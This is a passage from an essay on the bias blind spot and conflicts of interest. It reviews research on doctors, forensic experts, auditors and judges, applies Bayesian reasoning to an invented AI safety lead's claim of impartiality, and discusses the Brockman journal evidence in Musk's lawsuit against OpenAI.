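Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this account in 2007 by asking people how they had assessed bias. People said that they had looked inward more when judging themselves, and that when judging others they had thought more about how people generally behave. In another experiment, people read what appeared to be an article from the journal *Science* about unconscious influences on judgement. Reading it eliminated the blind spot, according to *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (Lindner, Graser and Nosek, 2014). This is what we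 would expect if trust in introspection causes the blind spot, though the article may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found much weaker support for the idea that trust in introspection causes the blind spot. Its 404 participants said they had thought more about general behaviour than about inner motives even when judging themselves, although the difference was smaller than when they judged others. How much they favoured introspection for themselves had a correlation of only 0.11 with the size of their blind spot, and so explained about 1 per cent of the variation between people. But if nearly everyone trusts introspection too much, that could cause the blind spot and still explain little of why some people have a larger one than others. The participants also had to report their own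 mental strategies, which people may not do accurately.

Mandel and colleagues think much of the effect may come from the way researchers ask. The descriptions tell participants that people show a certain bias. A participant who believes this will rate the average person as biased, but has learned nothing about themselves. In an experiment with 653 people, 74 per cent rated others above the middle of the scale on average, and 50 per cent rated themselves above it. The students in the first Stanford survey also rated one of their parents, about as leniently as they rated themselves. This fits the idea that people apply the general statement to strangers but not to anyone they know well.

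This explanation, if complete, would mean that the blind spot matters little outside the laboratory, but it does not easily account for the pairs of students, who judged a particular partner with that partner's opinion in front of them. It also does not explain why the negotiating agents studied by Moore and colleagues admitted to only an eighth of the bias their roles had produced, since that experiment compared their estimates with a measured effect rather than with their opinion of anyone else. The surveys may exaggerate the gap between how people see themselves and how they see others, but the evidence that people underestimate their own bias does not depend on those surveys.

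### Intelligence and feeling objective

Research gives a company little reason to expect that a very able safety lead would judge herself more accurately. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, studied biases in reasoning and found that cognitive ability did not reduce the blind spot for any of them. If anything, abler people had a larger one. Mandel and colleagues also found a larger blind spot in abler people in two experiments using a proper test of ability, with a correlation of 0.20 each time. In one experiment this was because abler people rated themselves as less biased, and in the other because they rated other people as more biased.

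West and colleagues say most cognitive biases are less common among abler people. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out to correct a magazine article that gave the impression that these findings show clever people are more biased. The lead's ability may well help her avoid some errors in reading test results, but it gives a listener no reason to trust her more when she says she has avoided them.

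Feeling objective might even make people act with more bias. In *I think it, therefore it's true* (2007), Uhlmann and Cohen led some participants to think of themselves as objective before they judged job applicants. This increased discrimination against women, particularly among participants who endorsed stereotypes. Uhlmann and Cohen suggested that people who feel objective assume their thoughts are valid, and so act on them more readily.

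Lindner and colleagues tried a similar experiment on age discrimination with about 1,590 people. The participants judged a man applying to be marketing manager at a fashionable company, whose application gave his age as either 31 or 54. Those who answered questions about how objective they were before deciding rated the younger man 4.23 and the older man 3.95 on a six-point scale. Those who answered such questions only after deciding rated them about equally, at 4.00 and 4.07.

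Another group first answered questions that invited them to admit to bias, such as whether they agreed with the mild statement "My decision making can be influenced by my personal biases". They also favoured the younger man, by 4.18 to 3.97. Lindner and colleagues think that these questions backfired by reminding people how objective they were. On average, only 47 per cent agreed even slightly that they could be biased, while 96 per cent of those who answered the other set agreed that they were objective. But the result would be the same if any questions about one's own judgement had this effect, whatever people answered.

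*Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that a repeat of one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, this time with male students in Japan, found no significant effects. The evidence that feeling objective increases bias is therefore mixed, and the effect on age discrimination was small. But none of these experiments suggests that feeling objective makes people fairer.

Reminding people of their duty to be fair did not help much either. Half of Lindner and colleagues' participants read a sentence saying that the law forbids discrimination by age, among other things. They rated both applicants a little higher, but the gap between the two did not change. Compared with the other participants, they also said expertise had mattered more to their decision and age less. If an AI company has its safety lead sign a declaration of impartiality before every review, the declaration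 may change how she describes her reasons more than what she decides.

### People who really are less biased

Some people are less biased than average, and the lead may be one of them. The blind spot is a finding about groups, so it doesn't show that any particular person who claims to be fairer than her peers is wrong. But if such claims were generally accurate, the people who claimed the largest advantage would tend to be the least biased.

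Researchers have found little sign that people who claim to be less biased than others actually are. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a questionnaire to measure how much less biased than others a person believes they are. Scores had little or no relation to people's general ability to make good decisions. West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases. Mandel and colleagues measured six biases and compared them with what people had said about themselves. Those who claimed a larger advantage were less biased on only one, the halo effect, in which one good quality improves a person's opinion of unrelated ones. Six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance would produce at least one such result by luck about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

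A weak relationship may still exist. Mandel and colleagues measured each bias with a single short task, which is a rough measure, and nobody had a serious stake in the answers. People can also more plausibly tell whether a large bonus affected them than whether they are prone to the halo effect. So the research supports treating a claim of impartiality as weak evidence, but not disregarding it.

A strong belief in one's own impartiality may also make a person harder to correct. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice and gained less from training designed to reduce a different bias. A lead who is sure she is fair may therefore be slower to listen when a tester tells her the model can do more than the results suggest.

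If the company chose its lead because she had often decided against her own interest, a listener should be more inclined to think her impartial from the start. Her record is the evidence, and a listener can weigh it whether or not she claims to be impartial.

### What the lead's claim is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that she was impartial once she has claimed to be:

P(impartial | claim) = P(impartial) × P(claim | impartial) / [P(impartial) × P(claim | impartial) + P(biased) × P(claim | biased)]

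Here "biased" means that the shares changed how she judged the results. Nobody has measured any of the quantities in the formula for overseers of AI, so every input below is illustrative. Suppose that a listener initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she was impartial. Suppose also that 95 per cent of impartial leads would claim impartiality, with a few too cautious to do so, and that 85 per cent of biased leads would claim it too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, and the probability becomes

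0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.38 / 0.89 ≈ 0.43

Of 1,000 such leads, 400 would be impartial, and 380 of those would say so. Of the 600 biased leads, 510 would also claim to be impartial. In total, 890 leads would make the claim, and 380 of them would be right. Hearing the claim therefore raises a listener's estimate of the chance that a lead is impartial from 40 to 43 per cent.

Other inputs would give much the same answer as long as nearly everyone claims to be impartial. Suppose that 96 per cent of leads do, the share of Lindner and colleagues' participants who agreed that they were objective. Even if every impartial lead made the claim, the probability that a lead who makes it is impartial could not exceed 0.40 / 0.96, or about 42 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because the participants were describing their judgement in general, not a decision in which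 they had a stake.

Now suppose that the lead takes a blind test instead. She judges a set of disguised files that includes some of her own company's models, and passes if her verdicts closely match those she gave when she knew whose models they were. Say that impartial leads pass 80 per cent of the time, because even a fair reviewer is not perfectly consistent, and that biased leads pass 30 per cent of the time, because some results are too clear for a bias to matter. If she passes, the probability that she is impartial rises from 40 per cent to

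0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

If she fails, it falls to 0.08 / 0.50, or 16 per cent. The test is far from perfect, but a listener learns something useful from either result.

A listener can learn much more from an admission of bias than from a denial, but would hear an admission from only 110 of the 1,000 leads. With the original inputs, 5 per cent of impartial leads and 15 per cent of biased ones would not claim to be impartial. If we count all of these answers as admissions, the probability that a lead who made one was impartial is 0.02 / 0.11, or about 18 per cent.

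### Several people vouching for the same person

Companies often answer doubts about one person by having others vouch for them. Suppose that four colleagues join the lead in saying that she was impartial, and that each of the five statements has the same likelihood ratio of 1.12. It is easiest to combine them using odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The listener starts with odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. If the statements are independent, the odds become

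0.67 × 1.12⁵ ≈ 1.16

This corresponds to a probability of about 54 per cent. By the same calculation, nine independent statements would count as much as one pass on the blind test.

Statements about the lead are independent if, once we know whether she was impartial, what one person said about her doesn't help us predict what another will say. Colleagues' statements are rarely independent in this sense. Colleagues may have no evidence apart from the lead's own account, or they may hold shares themselves and want the same release. They may also have worked with her for years, and the Stanford students' lenient ratings of their parents suggest that people judge those close to them about as generously as they judge themselves.

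Suppose the four colleagues are mostly repeating what the lead told them. Once she has claimed to be impartial, each of them vouches for her 98 per cent of the time if she was and 97 per cent of the time if she wasn't. Each statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and together the four raise the probability that she was impartial from 43 to 44 per cent. If they would always repeat her claim, their statements would not change the probability at all.

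A listener can find out which case is closer to the truth by asking each colleague how they know. A colleague who watched her argue for delaying a profitable release has their own evidence, and their statement could be worth much more than 1.12. Four colleagues who all cite the same meeting should count as roughly one witness.

### When a self-report would be informative

A claim of impartiality would count for more if biased people made it less often. In the example, 85 per cent of biased leads make it, possibly for different reasons. Suppose that 70 per cent of biased leads do not know they are biased and claim impartiality in good faith. The other 30 per cent know or suspect it, and half of them deny it because they would lose too much by admitting it.

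If the company could ensure that leads lost little by admitting bias, all those who know they are biased might admit it, and only 70 per cent of biased leads would still claim impartiality. The table below compares this case with the original and two others. All inputs are illustrative, and the listener's starting estimate is always 40 per cent.

| Situation | Impartial leads who claim impartiality | Biased leads who claim impartiality | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a lead who makes the claim is impartial |
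|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting bias is costly | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 43% |
| Admitting bias is cheap, but most biased leads are unaware of it | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 48% |
| Admitting bias is cheap, and most biased leads are aware of it | 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 61% |
| Impartial leads are more cautious than biased ones | 70% | 85% | 0.82 | 35% |

Making it easier to admit bias helps only a little by itself, because it makes people more candid without making them more aware of their bias. If the lead were both candid and aware, their word would count almost as much as the blind test.

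The lead loses little by admitting a possible bias if she can pass the decision to a colleague without losing pay or standing, and if nobody treats the bias as misconduct. But if she wants the release, she may be reluctant to hand over the decision, since her colleague might block it. A company could reduce this reluctance by asking her before the test results arrive, when she does not yet know whether stepping aside would help or hurt the release.

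Awareness is harder to improve, but it may help to ask the lead how much her shares could have influenced her, rather than whether they did. Moore and colleagues asked their agents how much they could have been influenced.

In the last row of the table, claiming to be impartial counts against a person. This would happen if impartial people were usually more careful, and so more likely to say that they couldn't be sure. West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding bias, which gives little support to that assumption or to trusting a lead because she talks modestly about her own biases. And if a company began to reward modest answers, biased leads would soon learn to give them.

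## How doctors, forensic experts, auditors and judges assessed their own independence

A company that can't give its safety lead a blind test can still look at how people in other professions have behaved under similar pressures. Doctors accept meals and fees from drug companies, forensic psychologists are hired by one side of a case, and auditors check the accounts of the firms that pay them. Judges rarely have money at stake in a case, but the law relies on them to ignore what should not influence them.

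### Doctors and drug companies

American doctors receive more than $2 billion a year in personal payments from drug and device makers, most often as meals, travel and fees for speaking or consulting, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*. For *Of principles and pens* (2001), Steinman and colleagues surveyed 105 trainee doctors about such gifts. Sixty-one per cent said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent believed that other doctors were similarly unaffected. Thirteen thought it inappropriate to accept conference lunches and 18 thought it inappropriate to accept pens, yet all of them had accepted these gifts.

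Researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine put a similar question to more than 500 doctors and students in 2008. About 36 per cent thought gifts or food affected their own prescribing, and 52 per cent thought their colleagues were influenced, according to ACP Internist's *Guidelines getting tougher on industry, but physicians are not* (2010). The survey's lead author, Deborah Korenstein, said that the 2001 survey had found almost the same thing. Doctors' views of themselves were similar, since 39 per cent of the earlier group had not claimed to be unaffected. But 84 per cent of that group had doubted other doctors, compared with 52 per cent at Mount Sinai, so the gap between how doctors see themselves and how they see their colleagues probably depends on the question's wording and who answers it.

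Neither survey shows that the doctors were wrong about themselves, since some may be unaffected. To check their answers, researchers need to know what the doctors prescribed.

Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 36 studies that compared payments with prescribing. Medical Xpress' *Industry payments consistently linked to physician prescribing* (2020) reports that in 30 of them, every analysis found that payments were associated with more prescribing, while the other six had mixed results. The review also found that prescribing rose after payments and was higher when payments were larger. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) describes these patterns as a sign that the payments caused the increase. The patterns are not conclusive, because a company has good reason to spend most on doctors who already like its drug or seem likely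 to start prescribing it.

Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, dealt with much of this problem by following each doctor's prescribing of each drug over time, so a doctor's lasting preference for a drug could not explain a change. Paid and unpaid doctors followed similar trends before a payment, but the paid doctors' prescribing rose in the months just after it. A company might still time its visits for when a doctor's interest is already growing, but the result is good evidence that payments affect prescribing.

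The effect was small. Monthly sales of the drugs averaged 4 per cent higher in the year after the payment, which Medical Xpress (2020) described as well below some earlier estimates. A doctor who had written 25 prescriptions a month for a drug would now write 26, and could easily miss the change. The effect may also have varied widely between doctors. If payments led one doctor in five to prescribe 20 per cent more and had no effect on the rest, the average increase would be 4 per cent, and four doctors in five would be right to deny any influence. The surveys did not match doctors' denials with their prescriptions, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 61 per cent were wrong.

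Payments also seem to influence prescribing most when the drugs are about equally good. Carey and colleagues found that payments had little effect on the quality of the drugs doctors prescribed. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors whom the manufacturers had paid moved patients to cheaper generic versions as quickly as other doctors. The researchers also looked for evidence of the industry's claim that company visits educate doctors, and found none.

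The most recent review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026), covers ten American studies of painkillers. Of 44 comparisons, 38 linked payments or other contact with companies to more prescribing or spending. The other six linked less prescribing to policies that restricted marketing, so all 44 results were in the direction we would expect if companies influence doctors. But they should count as far fewer than 44 independent findings, because several of the studies used the same two government databases. Gharbia and colleagues had moderate confidence in the results for prescribing volume and spending, and warned that unmeasured differences between doctors might explain part of them.

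Doctors may also rely on drug companies more than their own opinion of the companies' information justifies. Anderson, Silverman and colleagues surveyed 251 obstetricians and gynaecologists for *Factors Associated With Physicians' Reliance on Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives* (2009). Those who gave patients free samples were more likely to consult sales representatives about new drugs, even compared with doctors who thought equally well of the representatives' information. The survey can't show that the samples caused this, since doctors who see representatives often will also receive more samples. But if the samples did cause it, a doctor who said "I listen to them because they are informative" would be giving only part of the explanation.

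### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous an offender is. In the United States, one of the opposing sides usually hires these experts, who are supposed to give the same opinion whichever side pays. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether they do in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

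They offered experts free training on two common risk-assessment tools in return for scoring some case files later, at $100 a file. When the experts came back, a lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He discussed the case with them for about 15 minutes. There was no such case, and all 108 experts scored the same files. Only four guessed the truth, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

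Experts working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on the Psychopathy Checklist, on average, than experts working for the defence. A score of 30 or more usually counts as high. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in less than 3 per cent of pairs.

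The other tool, the Static-99R, leaves less to the expert's judgement, and its scores depended less on which side had hired the expert. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) puts the gaps between the two sides at 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations on the checklist but only 0.14 to 0.42 on the Static-99R, where they were not statistically significant. This fits the finding that motives affect judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous.

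Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could see how they compared. The experts still thought other people were the ones at risk. Those in public service suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe follow-up surveys in which experts knew about the problem in general but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports other surveys in which experts named willpower and introspection as ways to correct a bias.

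The experts had some excuse, because they could not tell from their own scores how they would have scored the same offender if the other side had hired them. An expert who gave a high score might simply be strict, and some experts were probably unaffected by the lawyer.

In real trials, lawyers can also choose experts who already lean their way. Short describes an earlier study by Murrie and colleagues of 23 Texas trials, in which the gap on the checklist was 1.03 standard deviations. That gap was larger than the one in the experiment, perhaps because lawyers had selected sympathetic experts or because the experts had spent longer with the side that hired them. With so few trials, the difference may also be due to chance. But selection can't explain the gap in the experiment, because the researchers assigned experts to sides at random.

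Newer experiments have had less consistent results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people in Germany, mostly psychologists and psychology students, to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them. Who hired them made no significant difference to their credibility ratings. However, participants hired by the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those hired by the alleged victim's side did. Having half of the participants compare rival explanations in a structured table did not reduce this difference.

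Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments on credibility assessments. Letters from the hiring side biased people's judgements in one set, but similar letters had no such effect in the other. The participants in Otzipka and Volbert's own study had less experience than Murrie's experts and never met a lawyer, and there were too few of them to rule out a small effect on the verdict. If the study's result holds, bias may show more in the evidence an expert's report emphasises than in its conclusion.

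### Auditors and their clients

Companies choose and pay the auditors who certify their accounts, and these auditors describe themselves as independent in the reports they sign. Moore and colleagues also ran an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into it.

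Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference. Having the auditors work out the right accounting for themselves before they saw the company's version did not help significantly either.

The auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. They also had no real client to please, so ordinary audits might produce a stronger bias. But their answers had no consequences, and a person may think harder before signing a real report. The evidence is also too thin to support a conclusion about the whole profession. If the role had no effect, a difference at least this large would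 still arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and the difference on a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the items in the accounts, was not statistically significant.

Moore and colleagues did not report asking the auditors how far their role had influenced them. The companion experiments did find people underestimating their own bias, but those people were not auditors. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The experiment with auditors is consistent with this theory, but it would also be consistent with the auditors knowing they were being lenient.

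### Judges

*Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reports that 35 of 36 judges at a conference rated themselves in the top half of attendees at avoiding racial prejudice in their decisions. If the 36 were typical of the judges there, about 17 of the 35 must have been wrong.

Judges also seem to misjudge how irrelevant information affects a decision. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) describes an experiment in which administrative law judges decided how much to award a secretary who had lost her job after complaining about a supervisor's ethnic insults. All the judges read that she had seen a similar case on a television show, and half also read that the plaintiff on the show had received $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without the figure and $50,000 with it. In a separate group of appellate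 judges, all said that the testimony containing the figure was inadmissible, but 87 per cent said that admitting it in a case decided without a jury would be a harmless error.

In other experiments, judges fined a nightclub more for breaking a noise rule when it was called "Club 11,866" than when it was called "Club 58". They also gave a sentence of about nine years when they answered in years, but 63 months (just over five years) when they answered in months. Judges mostly failed to disregard evidence they had ruled inadmissible, though they did better with evidence from confessions and searches that broke the rules. None of these judges had anything to gain from a particular outcome, so the experiments are weak evidence about how personal stakes affect judgement. But they do show that people trained to judge impartially can still miss influences on their decisions.

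The findings on race are more encouraging. In one experiment, members of the public were 90 per cent likely to convict a Black defendant and 70 per cent likely to convict a white one on the same facts. Judges were 80 per cent likely to convict either, Jeffrey Rachlinski told the ABA Journal's *Asked and Answered*. Their verdicts did not correlate with their scores on a reaction-time test of racial associations. *Getting Explicit About Implicit Bias* (Donald, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2020) reports that 80 per cent of white judges more strongly associated Black faces with negative words on that test, and calls the influence of unconscious bias on judges "subtle".

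So judges can overrate their fairness compared with other judges and still treat defendants equally. They may have done so here because the case made the defendant's race obvious and they knew it should not matter. They may also have guessed what the researchers were testing. A safety lead's shares are obvious to her too, so she has a chance to correct for their influence, which the judges did not have with the television award. But the agents in Moore and colleagues' study also knew which side they were on, and they still did not correct enough.

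### A starting estimate

A listener most needs to know how often people in the lead's position reach a favourable verdict only because they have a stake in it. The studies of doctors, forensic experts and auditors allow a rough estimate.

About one in 26 of the prescriptions doctors write for a drug after a payment, or 4 per cent, depend on that payment. For auditors, 8 of every 29 approvals, or about 28 per cent, depended on who had hired them. The auditors' figure is a minimum, because some auditors may have become stricter when they worked for the company, in which case more of the others must have become lenient to produce the same figure.

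For forensic experts the calculation takes a few assumptions. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that half of neutral experts would score an offender above the cut-off, and that neutral experts fall midway between the two sides. If the two sides are 0.85 standard deviations apart, prosecution experts score 0.425 higher than neutral ones, and 66.5 per cent of them put the offender above the cut-off. The share of their high scores that they owe to their side is then

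(66.5 − 50) / 66.5 ≈ 25%

With the smallest gap on the checklist, 0.55 standard deviations, the same calculation gives 18 per cent.

| Profession | Comparison | Cases | Favourable decisions due to the payment or side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | After a payment and before it | All prescriptions for the drug | About 4% |
| Forensic experts | Working for the prosecution and neutral | Offenders near the cut-off | About 18–25% |
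| Auditors | Working for the company and for an investor | Accounts the rules do not settle | At least 28% |

The figure for doctors is probably lower partly because it includes many patients for whom the choice of drug was clear, while the other two figures concern borderline cases. A release decision based on ambiguous test results is also borderline, so a listener might start by assuming roughly a one in four chance that the lead's approval depended on her stake, and a much lower chance if the model had clearly passed every test.

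The chance that the lead was biased could be much higher than the chance that bias changed her decision. In the calculation for forensic experts, working for the prosecution raised every expert's score, but three-quarters or more of the high scores would have been above the cut-off anyway. The lead's shares may likewise have made her read the results too favourably without changing her decision. The lower figure is the one needed to decide whether to rely on this approval, but someone deciding whether to let her judge the next ten releases should also consider the higher one, because a bias that made no difference this time may change a later decision.

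### How overseers of AI differ

Overseers of AI get little feedback on their judgement. Suppose that bias makes the lead approve models with a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, when she would otherwise have accepted only 2 per cent. After 20 releases, there is a 36 per cent chance that she has seen no incident (0.95²⁰), compared with 67 per cent under the stricter standard (0.98²⁰). She could not tell from her record which standard she had followed. This lack of feedback raises the estimate, since she has little chance to discover and correct a bias. But it probably shouldn't raise it much, because the other professions also get poor feedback on bias. More experienced auditors did no better, and forensic experts who saw their scores still thought the problem lay with others.

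An AI overseer can have far more at stake than a meal, a $400 fee or an imaginary client. In the studies of doctors, larger payments went with more prescribing. This suggests, but does not prove, that shares worth several years' salary could bias a person more. But a large stake is also harder for the overseer and her colleagues to overlook. On balance, larger stakes should probably raise our estimate of the bias, but experiments with such small sums can't show by how much. Unlike an expert who misjudges an offender, an overseer would also suffer from a catastrophe, which gives her a reason to be accurate. This reason is weaker if she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, and her shares may have biased that judgement.

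Professional norms have had much longer to develop in medicine, auditing and law than in AI safety, but the evidence that norms alone protect people's judgement is weak. Anderson and colleagues found that doctors who had read guidelines on dealing with drug companies relied on sales representatives no less than other doctors in the same kind of practice. In an experiment with 38 people, Short found that information about an expert witness's duty to the court did not reduce bias towards the side that had hired the witness, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit. There is better evidence for policies that restrict companies' access to doctors. The newness of AI safety's norms is therefore a small reason to expect overseers of AI to do worse than these professions, and a lack of enforceable rules would be a larger one.

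The estimate is lower for the safety lead because her job differs from that of the forensic experts in the experiment. They worked for one side of a lawsuit, and an expert in that position may think the other side's expert will make up for anything she leaves out. A safety lead is supposed to look for reasons against a release as well as for it, and her colleagues may respect her more for finding them. How much this helps depends on whether the company rewards her for delaying a release. Working for a public body does not guarantee neutrality either. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 forensic evaluators, in which those employed by state agencies reported risk scores more as prosecution experts did than as defence experts did. A government evaluator of AI could similarly come to share her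 agency's outlook, whether the agency mainly wants to prevent accidents or to attract investment.

Some overseers of AI chose the work because they fear the technology. The closest parallel is Tess Neal's 2016 survey of 206 forensic psychologists, which Short describes. In the survey, 68 per cent would accept a death-penalty case whether the request came from the prosecution, the defence or the court, but 9 per cent would work only for the defence. Psychologists who supported the death penalty less were more likely to refuse to work for the prosecution, so their opinions had influenced which cases they took before any lawyer could influence them.

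If the lead joined the company because she feared AI, her fear may counteract the influence of her shares. The chance that her approval depended on the shares is then lower than one in four, because she approved something she was inclined to block. But her fear also inclines her to block models and warn the public about them, so a listener should allow for it when she does, just as they would allow for her shares when she approves a model. If she joined because she believed that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones, though, she may see every delay as a danger, and then her fear and her shares both incline her to approve the release.

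## Comparing what AI developers say of their motives with the record

The safety lead is invented, but many real overseers of AI have described their motives in public, and some have left records that outsiders can compare with what they said. Four kinds of record are especially useful, though all can mislead.

| Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes from the time | The writer was not trying to persuade the people now judging them | A note may record a passing thought, and opponents choose which lines to quote |
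| Costly acts | People seldom pay for a motive they don't have | The act may have cost less than it seems, or served another purpose |
| Kept or changed commitments | They show what someone did when a promise became inconvenient | A change may reflect new evidence, and a kept promise may never have been inconvenient |
| Colleagues' accounts | Colleagues saw conduct that outsiders did not | They may have their own stakes, or may be repeating one another |

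### Greg Brockman's journal

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would work for humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a financial return. One founder, Elon Musk, gave it $38 million, left in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business that made them rich. His lawyers obtained a journal Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years, so outsiders can compare the purpose the founders announced with what one of them wrote in private.

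In 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing whether to create a "B-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. That September Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, emailed Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the non-profit structure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Two months later Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

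The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, cited these writings in January 2026 when she refused to throw out Musk's fraud claims. The Next Web quotes her as writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". But at that stage a judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find for the person suing, so she was not ruling that Brockman had deceived anyone.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer extracts and gives another explanation. It says Musk was pressing Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, to commit to the non-profit on his terms, and that they never did. On this account, Brockman was warning himself against making a promise he might break, as an honest person might. His wording supports this, because he writes that if they made a commitment and then created a B-corp, it would turn out to be a lie.

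Other lines in the same entry are harder to explain this way. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also expected that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company, just without him. OpenAI says the preference for a B-corp was no secret. But Brockman knew what he had told Musk, and he thought the accusation would be correct if they went ahead.

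Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert to a B-corp without Musk. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, after Musk had left. According to the company, Musk left because he thought it could not raise enough money, and he supported the others in trying. If this account is right, the 2019 change differed from what Brockman had condemned, but if the others had manoeuvred Musk out, it was much closer. The entry is good evidence of Brockman's views in November 2017, but by 2019 he may have changed his mind, or his conscience may have troubled him less.

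In 2017, Brockman also wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion. He also testified that the mission was his first priority. The note is consistent with that, since a person can care most about a mission and still want to be rich, but it does show that he was thinking about money while the founders were deciding on OpenAI's structure.

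Private notes can also support a public explanation. OpenAI has long said that it needed a for-profit company because donations could not pay for its research. In his 2017 journal entries, Brockman was already worrying about how to raise money, and he recorded Musk's warning that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion required. So OpenAI did not invent this reason after the fact. But the journal records several motives, and it can't show how much each one influenced the founders.

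OpenAI's lawyers complained that Musk's team had picked the worst lines from hundreds of pages. To see why this matters, suppose that a founder who cares mostly about the mission has a 1 per cent chance of writing something that looks greedy on any given page, and that a founder who cares mostly about money has a 5 per cent chance. In a 300-page journal, the chance of finding at least one such line is

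1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

for the first founder and almost 100 per cent for the second. The existence of a greedy line therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. The number of such lines would be much more informative, because we would expect about three from the founder who cares about the mission and 15 from the other. These figures are invented, and a line about a specific lie means more than a stray thought about wealth. Still, a reader should ask how typical a quotation is before relying on it. The extracts in OpenAI's reply have the same weakness, since the company chose them and left a gap in the middle of the most damaging entry.

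### Testimony from former colleagues

Musk's lawyers also tried to discredit Altman with testimony from people who had worked with him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) names Mira Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner. Toner sat on the board that removed Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned within days.

These witnesses saw far more of Altman's conduct than an outsider could. But Murati and Sutskever have since founded their own AI companies, and Toner had a decision to defend. Their agreement is strong evidence only to the extent that each describes what they saw firsthand.

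Their testimony is also more direct evidence about Altman's candour than about his motives. A chief executive might mislead a board to enrich himself, to keep his job, or because he believes the board will damage the mission. In each case, people should worry about relying on his assurances, but they would need further evidence to establish why he misled the board.

### What the jury decided

Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). His stated aim, according to a filing, was to streamline the case (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI*). Of all his claims, fraud bore most directly on whether anyone had meant to deceive him. Jurors heard only the claims that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly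 enriched themselves, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had helped with the breach.

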